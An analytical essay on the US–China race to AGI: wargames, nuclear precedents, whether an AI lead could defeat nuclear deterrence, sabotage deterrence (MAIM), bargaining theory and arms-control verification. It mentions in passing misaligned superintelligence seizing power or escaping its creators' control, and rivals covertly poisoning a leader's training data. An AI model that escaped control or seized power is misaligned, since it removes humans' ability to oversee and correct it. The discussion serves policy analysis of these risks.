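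The RAND Corporation has run a larger series of exercises. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions covering nine crises and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players, advising an American president, first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted government support because it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

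Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

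The same news about China led some players towards racing and others towards a deal. In the formal models' terms, they disagreed about how harmful a catastrophe would be and how valuable winning was, and their advice followed from those estimates. Predd and colleagues did not run a version without the Chinese programme, so their exercise cannot show how much rivalry alone changed anyone's attitude to safety. RAND's stated aim is to prepare officials rather than to predict what they will do.

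A game's starting assumptions can decide its result. In one game that used a design by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the competent and worried government, but it had much less leverage than America. The other players behaved more or less as expected, and the AIs won easily. Two games are only anecdotal evidence.

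### Two cases from the nuclear age

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and work continued. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that the project tolerated more risk than it might otherwise have, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere at the first test. It warns that a government could make the same mistake with AGI if it wrongly believed that a rival was close to building it.

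Germany was not close to building a bomb, and American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. It surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. Fear of a German bomb therefore can't explain why the Americans accepted the remaining risk when they ran the test, although they were still at war with Japan. The case is better evidence that a project begun out of fear of a rival can continue without one. It is only weak evidence of carelessness, since the physicists took the danger seriously enough to calculate it.

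In the early 1960s, the United States made its nuclear weapons safer despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It kept thousands of them in Europe, some on allied aircraft, and little prevented a rogue officer or an ally from using one. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons so that nobody could arm them without a code. American officials discussed the locks in public, partly because they hoped the Soviets would fit their own.

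The locks did not make any weapon less destructive, and they gave the president more control. The military was less enthusiastic about locks that might delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that commanders had set the code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would not slow a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the armed forces accepted safety measures that did not slow them down and bypassed one that did, much as the models would predict for AI developers.

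### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri thinks that deregulating AI for national security defeats its own purpose. He calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation a lot, and the lead is worth the added danger.

He rejects all three. He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He thinks clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. He expects deregulation to make disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term and later to put biological weapons within reach of many more people. He fears that in the long run it will lead states to deploy AGI they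 cannot control. All countries become less safe if each deregulates because the others might.

People who think regulation would make America lose its lead have good answers to some of this. Percentages understate the American lead, which was still six to eight months in mid-2026. If AI systems take over AI research, even a temporary lead of a few months might be enough to win for good, if it comes at the right moment. A rule that added two months of testing before each new stage of development could use up a quarter to a third of the American lead, and it would not bind China. Tesla and BYD had decades to benefit from environmental rules, in a market where no company's success could put its competitors permanently out of business.

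This reply is strongest against rules that delay development, but many rules would not delay it. While a company trains its next model, it can test whether the finished one would help someone make biological weapons. Requiring laboratories to protect their models from theft would probably lengthen America's lead. Even a rule that slowed American development would shrink the lead less than it seems if it also slowed the Chinese laboratories that benefit from following American work.

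Abiri's claim that good regulation helps innovation is most convincing for precautions that take little time or money, which need the least defending. It does little to justify a rule that makes a laboratory pause for six months before letting AI systems design their successors. The case for that rule has to rest on the danger of losing control of AI, and US policymakers would be much easier to persuade if China had accepted the same rule.

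## Whether one state could win decisively

A government that slows its AI laboratories gives up part of its lead, and how much that matters depends on what it could have done with the lead. People who favour racing think the lead could give a state a decisive strategic advantage. If they are wrong, coming second in AI would be more like coming second in computing or aviation, which many countries have survived.

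### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over the work of improving AI. The improved systems would do that work faster and produce still better ones, a process called an intelligence explosion.

Suppose the United States automates research six months before China, and automated research is ten times as fast as human research. By the time China does the same, the United States will have made five years' worth of progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a similar guess by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting military advantage to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap*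 (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

He also thinks a democracy would be a much safer winner. A dictatorship with superintelligence could watch and manipulate its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, and it could do the same abroad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related argument in 2024, when he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

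Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, including alignment, during the intelligence explosion. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

*Against racing to AGI* gives two more arguments for speed before rejecting the conclusion. If aligned AGI would cure diseases and make people much richer, each year of delay leaves people sicker and poorer than they could have been. Researchers may also need powerful AI systems to learn how to align them, both as objects of study and as assistants, in which case slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. But these are reasons to build AGI soon whether or not anyone else is building it. The case for racing a rival depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, because otherwise the loser can catch up.

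### From a lead to military power

In the example, China also moves ten times as fast once it automates its own research, so the American lead stays at six months. The United States would therefore have about six months to use its five years' worth of better technology, unless it could stop China from catching up. The gap could also widen if American AI kept improving faster, which is possible because automated researchers run on compute and the United States has far more of it.

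Rivals could close the gap sooner by stealing the leader's technology. Soviet spies got key information out of the Manhattan Project, and no company can yet protect a model from the most capable states. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in AI, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to build their own and stay roughly level.

The leader would then have to turn better ideas into weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this would take a long time, as he explains in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, factories have to build the drones, and then an army has to learn to use them. Each step takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

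Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could do more. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, it could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots, because so much aerospace work is desk work. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending.

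If AI made all the design and testing free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale points out that production costs include components whose prices mostly cover design and testing, so AI could reduce some of those costs too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible, but a factor of ten is still a guess.

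### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive victory. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A government fighting for its survival will accept very high risks. So even enormous wealth from AGI would not let the United States dictate terms to China, unless it could also find China's nuclear weapons, block their launch orders or shoot them down.

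Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, say AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But the attacker would need an enormous number of sensors, some of them in hostile waters, and the defender could jam them or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. A single missed submarine might carry 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

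Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could let a state track its rival's submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface if the sky is clear. He accepts that satellites would give only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines, and today's drones don't operate well enough on their own. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but according to Winter-Levy it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

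Missiles on trucks, which China and Russia both have, are more vulnerable. Finding them largely means recognising patterns in huge numbers of images, which AI does well. An attacker doesn't need an exact position, because it can cover a small enough area with nuclear warheads. Darkness and cloud used to help hide the trucks, but radar satellites can see through both. The defender can still put netting over roads, build decoys, use tunnels and, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Lalwani points out that several of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology.

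RAND held workshops on the problem in 2017. The resulting report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security". Lieutenant General John Shanahan makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about AI that could reliably locate submarines. In both cases, a state that loses confidence in its security may start to behave dangerously well before its rival can actually disarm it.

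### Missile defence and attacks on command systems

A missile flying between the United States and Russia or China takes about 30 minutes, at up to 20 times the speed of sound. The defence has to detect it, predict its path and hit it, and may face hundreds at once, plus decoys that imitate warheads. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data about the enemy's decoys, and the enemy could falsify that data by staging misleading tests. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

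Pimpale thinks AI would matter most through its effect on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. In his example, AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which makes defence cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. Even at equal prices, a much richer country might put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit.

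Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

Cyberattack is the hardest threat to assess, because states keep their command systems secret. An attacker might blind early-warning satellites or block the order to launch. But American nuclear command uses more than 150 separate systems, some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, and governments can disconnect the most important computers from outside networks. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to retaliate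 automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack to be temporary, and even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though it could delay them or make their operators doubt what they see. A delay would help an attacker that was ready to destroy the defender's weapons before they could be launched.

All of this would have to work at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. In reality the chances may not be independent, because one undiscovered trick might save many launchers at once. Missile defence could intercept the missiles from a few surviving launchers, so Pimpale treats it and a first strike as parts of one plan.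 But it would probably not stop a full load of missiles from one submarine.

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected forces. Edward Geist, of RAND, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer, a claim that Winter-Levy hesitates to accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to be certain, but it is little help to a president, who would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons while relying on a machine to have found every one of China's.

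Some strategists think an attack does not have to be perfect, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They argue that a state that could limit its losses this way could make more credible threats. Winter-Levy says that the US government has long taken this view, while most academics think that even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. If the government is right, a large AI lead could help a state considerably in a crisis without giving it a decisive advantage.

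### What the losing side could do

A state that feared losing its deterrent would probably start by building more missiles, decoys and submarines. Pimpale thinks it would eventually lose this contest if its rival could build the countermeasures more cheaply. The state might also plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. Either policy would make the state harder to disarm and an accidental war more likely.

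A state that is behind could also target the leader's AI. Stealing the leader's best model would be much cheaper than developing one, and altering the leader's training data might damage a model without anyone noticing for months. Cutting off the leader's supply of chips would be slower. Bombing its data centres would be the quickest option, but it could start a war.

Timing is difficult in each case. According to Pimpale, the losing side has to act before its rival has trained AI good enough to make the lead overwhelming. But at that stage the danger is still hypothetical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction would probably not attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research. It suggests that they would be more likely to take the risk if they could see that an intelligence explosion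 had begun, and compares this to the risk of nuclear war that the United States accepted in the Cuban missile crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, suggested that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert sabotage and possibly moving on to open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. States would not try because they would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought sabotage was already easy enough to put the great powers in this position. They feared that without such a deterrent,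 officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on detection. A nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation follows it, whereas under MAIM a state has to act beforehand, based on what it thinks is happening inside a rival's computers. Satellite images can show a huge data centre, but not whether it is running a chatbot or designing the next generation of AI.

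It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. AI systems already do much of the programming at AI companies, and their share of the work could rise from half to nearly all without any dramatic event. A state might start an unnecessary war by attacking early, or act too late if it waited for proof. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project also risks escalation. The victim might not know who was responsible, or might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an attack on its nuclear command. If the sabotage only delayed the project, the victim would have a strong reason to hide its next one better.

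Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these problems. They identify AI research that runs without humans as the most dangerous step, which gives spies something to look for. They want governments to discuss in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities so an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest that AI could help inspect projects without revealing their secrets. Defenders of MAIM can add that nuclear deterrence has survived for decades with vague thresholds.

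These answers help more with escalation than with detection. They also make MAIM look less like an alternative to a treaty, since governments that had agreed on how to recognise a bid for dominance would already have done much of the work of writing one. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage distinguishes between attacking a state for breaking agreed safety standards and attacking it out of fear when there are no standards. In the first case, everyone knows beforehand what would provoke an attack.

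### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence would neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it might win the race itself. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. The project is unlikely to stay secret, given the size of the data centres. And China would think it might win only if the race were so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. Better protection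 against spies doesn't solve the problem either, because China has more reason to bomb American AI if it can't steal it.

If the United States did build a superintelligence that could defeat every army, it could also defeat its creators if they lost control of it. For one state to gain such an advantage, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to test whether methods of control still worked. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would give the few people in charge of it as much power over Americans as over foreigners, and they could use that power to end the democracy the race was meant to save.

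Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They infer that even verification that is far from perfect could be good enough.

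A supporter of racing would reject the value of 2 for winning alone. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that winning alone is worth much less than its supporters believe, but they do not show how much less. Aschenbrenner could accept some risk of an American dictatorship and still prefer that risk to the near-certainty of a Chinese one.

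The threat of war is also weaker if leaders doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. A Chinese government that trusted its submarines would have little reason to bomb American data centres. But China and the United States would also have less to fear from the other winning the race. The argument is therefore strongest against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive, and weaker against those who think it probably wouldn't be but want to keep up in case it is. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

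### Whether racing serves the racer

*Against racing to AGI* lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned AI could seize power, a group could use aligned AI to seize power, states could fight a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks could bring down society, and people could gradually hand over control to obedient AI systems. These scenarios rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one is not a reason to dismiss the others.

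Several of these dangers would exist even if AGI arrived slowly, however, so a supporter of racing could say that they count against AGI itself rather than against getting there first. The case against racing depends on how much it adds to each danger. Racing clearly makes preventive war more likely, and it leaves developers less time to look for misalignment. It may not make a gradual surrender of control much worse, since companies competing within one country might bring that about by themselves.

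The paper concedes that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its rival does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. It adds that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.

The paper raises stronger objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to make AI safer, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner could answer that another administration might care more.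 But a president who had just accepted great danger to get ahead would then have to slow down right when speed seemed most valuable.

Racing is therefore much easier to justify as a way to avoid falling hopelessly behind than as a way to win. A state can protect its models from theft and make its nuclear forces harder to attack without reaching superintelligence first, and both measures would help it whether or not its rival raced.

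### When a decisive victory is plausible

A decisive victory is most plausible if AI research speeds up so suddenly that a few months bring many years' worth of progress, and if the leader can keep its methods secret. Winter-Levy points out that a state could quickly get better at analysing intelligence it already collects without its rivals noticing. They would notice sensors spreading across the oceans or thousands of interceptors going into orbit, and would have time to respond. A decisive victory would also require the rival's nuclear arsenal to be small or badly protected, and the leader's AI to be aligned. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be much easier to dominate.

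The leading state would also have to be willing to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a future leading state less reluctant to launch one. But he also expects a state capable of such a strike could get most of what it wanted by threatening to carry it out.

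Victory is least plausible if AI improves gradually, if models leak, or if the leader has to build physical hardware, including chips, to gain most of its advantage. It is also much less plausible against several nuclear powers than against one. If the United States could disarm China, it would still have to deal with Russia, which has many more warheads than China and would have seen China being disarmed.

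## Why rivals miss agreements that would benefit both

If neither the United States nor China can count on a decisive victory, both should prefer a settlement to a race that might end in war or in a misaligned superintelligence. But states have often fought when a settlement would have left both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains how this can happen even when both governments are rational and know that war will hurt them.

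### The bargaining range

Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to agree to them beforehand and save the lives and money. Fearon illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

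More generally, suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A *a* and B *b*. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If a settlement gives A a share *x* and B the rest, both prefer it to war when

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

These settlements make up the bargaining range, whose width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war. A stronger state can demand a bigger share, which moves the range but doesn't close it. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, so the range is narrow when the damage of a war seems small to both states compared with the value of the prize.

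The same reasoning applies to an arms race without fighting. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs each 10. If both think the race is safe, it is worth 40 to each, and they should accept any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If both think it has a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone, it is worth only 30 to each, and the range widens to between 30–70 and 70–30. Fear of misaligned AI should therefore make agreement easier, as long as both sides share it.

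Fearon finds three reasons why rational states might still miss agreements that would benefit both. They may have secrets and a motive to lie about them, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

### Secrets and bluffs

If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They can't both be right, so rational governments should be suspicious of such optimism, and they could resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know. But each government wants a good deal as well as peace, a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Thomas Schelling, a pioneer of bargaining theory. A weak state gets better terms if it seems strong, so its rival has reason to discount what it says.

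In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A state can make its threats more believable by taking steps that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising its army, but these steps can bring war closer.

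Strong states sometimes have to hide their strength. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians of its chances without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

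Like Japan, rivals in AI can lose an advantage by proving they have it. A government that proved it could break into its rival's networks would show the rival which vulnerabilities to fix. A laboratory that explained why its next model would be much better would give away the method. And since the best models may be unreleased, a country that was behind could falsely claim a secret breakthrough. What each side will accept depends on how it expects the race to go, so this secrecy could easily keep them from finding a deal that both would like.

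But better information doesn't always lead to peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler partly to find out what would satisfy him, and went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Long civil wars are also hard to blame on ignorance, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and determination well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

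### Prizes that only one side can have

The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. A throne is hard to divide, and probably nobody suggested that the candidates take turns. Fearon thinks few disputes are this hard to divide, because states can usually pay each other or offer concessions on other issues. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

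Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war at all. If only one side can have the prize, the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't do this because the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, and no promise made beforehand would bind it.

Only one country can be first to build superintelligence, but rivals could still divide much of what they want from it, such as the wealth it creates or a say in its military use. The difficulty is again that the winner might not keep its word.

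### Promises that a stronger state would break

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, suppose attacking first raises a player's chance of winning to 75 percent. A surprise attack is then worth $55, and no split of $100 gives both players that much. Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI has a similar structure. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914, but a smaller advantage still narrows the range of agreements both sides would keep.

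He thinks a more common danger is that one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states have to divide something worth 100 in each of three periods. If they fight now, each loses 20 from the fighting and has an even chance of winning everything for all three periods, so war is worth 130 to each. Both would prefer an even split, which would be worth 150 to each.

Now suppose one state is rising and will be able to take everything from the second period on. The most it can credibly offer its rival is the whole of the first period, worth 100. The declining state prefers to fight now, which is worth 130 to it. The war leaves both states worse off than an even split would have, even though neither is mistaken about anything.

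A binding promise would remove the reason to fight. If the rising state gave up everything in the first period and could guarantee its rival 20 in each later period, the declining state would get 140 and the rising state 160. Both would be better off than if they fought. Without a guarantee, the promise of 20 is worthless, because nothing would stop the rising state from keeping it when the second period came.

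Under Powell's general condition for this kind of war, bargaining fails if the rising state's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the rising state could get 130 by fighting now or 200 by waiting a period, a gain of 70. The surplus is 40, the total cost of the war, so the states fight.

Smaller or slower shifts in power are less dangerous. If the rising state could take only 80 percent of the later periods, the declining state could expect up to 140 from peace and would not fight. The declining state would also not fight if the shift came one period later, because it could receive all of the first period and, since it could still threaten war, at least 80 in the second.

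According to Fearon, a declining state may behave this way without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. China might therefore have a reason to sabotage an American AI project even if it were sure that the United States would never invade. An intelligence explosion could make the shift in power much larger and faster than in most of the historical cases.

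Concessions can shift power too. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. A country that gave up chips, or paused its research while its rival caught up, would also be weaker the next time the two negotiated.

A rising state can sometimes protect itself by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that in older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Governments can't easily stop their economies from growing, but they can decide not to start a training run. A shift in power caused by AI is therefore easier to prevent by agreement than one caused by economic growth, if the other side can tell that the run has not started.

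### When a rival is about to deploy AGI

Suppose a government has strong evidence that its rival will probably be able to deploy AGI within two years. The government can accept this, try to stop the rival by force or pressure, or negotiate an agreement before the rival deploys the system.

States have acquiesced to a rival's rise before, as Britain did when it let America overtake it as the leading power without a fight. Acquiescence avoids a war, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how carefully to test its AGI and what to use it for. A government that doubted that AGI would be decisive might accept that.

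Coercion could begin with sanctions and move on to sabotage or military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme faced sanctions and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of its centrifuges and delayed the programme but did not end it. Similar measures against the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers, and might also only delay their programmes.

The two sides would have to agree on when a system is safe enough to deploy and what its owner may do with it. Safety is probably easier to agree on than use, because no government wants a misaligned AI, although both sides would still have to accept the same tests. Few governments would object to using AGI for cancer research, but physics research might lead to new weapons, and preventing global catastrophes might involve monitoring other countries.

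The two years before deployment are like the first period in the worked example. The worried government has bargaining power because it can still threaten to interfere, and it may lose that power once its rival's AGI is running. A promise to negotiate after deployment would therefore be worth little to the worried government.

An agreement reached in time looks better for both sides than a fight, and less risky for the worried government than giving in. Each side still needs a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

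### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars, since both sides pay for weapons when they could have negotiated the same balance of power for free. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argue that states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see.

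One model has a state that might arm and a second state that monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

States need more intrusive inspections when a weapon is small, quick to build or similar to civilian products, and when cheating would bring a large advantage. Inspections are more dangerous for a state that keeps other secrets at the same sites. AI agreements face both problems, because the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, and a data centre may hold both, along with the company's most valuable models.

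Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. The monitoring state would discover any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so signing would not put it at a disadvantage. This would hold for an AI treaty only if complying did not make a country slower to respond, and a country that had closed its data centres and let its researchers leave would need time to start again.

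A state with nothing to hide about the weapons in question may still refuse inspections to protect its position in a future conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that a state can be better off refusing for this reason alone. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

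### Battleships, missiles and germs

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in the Washington and London naval treaties. They didn't need inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The treaties held back competition in these ships until the mid-1930s.

The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so only inspections could have caught cheating, and Britain feared that inspections would show its friends as well as its enemies how few supplies it had. France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and might have stopped believing in that guarantee if it had learned of the shortage.

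In the early 1980s, the United States proposed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that would let inspectors go anywhere at any time. American officials then realised they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. They later proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

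Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to both sides' belief that inspections had become safe enough. But Soviet politics had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted agreements with the West, and his government concluded that the military's objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting Soviet power. It is hard to know whether the less intrusive inspections would have been enough under a leader less eager for a deal.

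The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some of its germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

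Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that a cheating state could still hide its work in undeclared laboratories. According to Wasil and colleagues, it also worried that inspections would expose companies' confidential information. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the proposed inspections would have revealed more than was safe without revealing enough to deter cheating.

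Even inspections that work can end for reasons unrelated to the weapons. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, because of Western support for Ukraine. Still, bad relations don't rule out new agreements. War on the Rocks points out that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

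Some parts of AI development are easy to observe, as battleships were, while others are as easy to hide as germ weapons. The largest data centres take a long time to build and are visible from space, so a limit on their number or size might need few inspections. But a better training method can fit on a memory stick, and a laboratory could develop it without any outward sign. A limit on data centres alone would become less effective over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute.

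### What a broker would have to do

An AI adviser or mediator could help most when governments misjudge each other. It would have to give both sides a reason to be honest about what they would accept. It might also find that no settlement would satisfy both, as Britain found in 1939.

An AI verifier would have to be as discreet as the missile sensor, and also quick. If a country could gain a decisive advantage within three months of breaking the treaty, an accurate report after four months would come too late.

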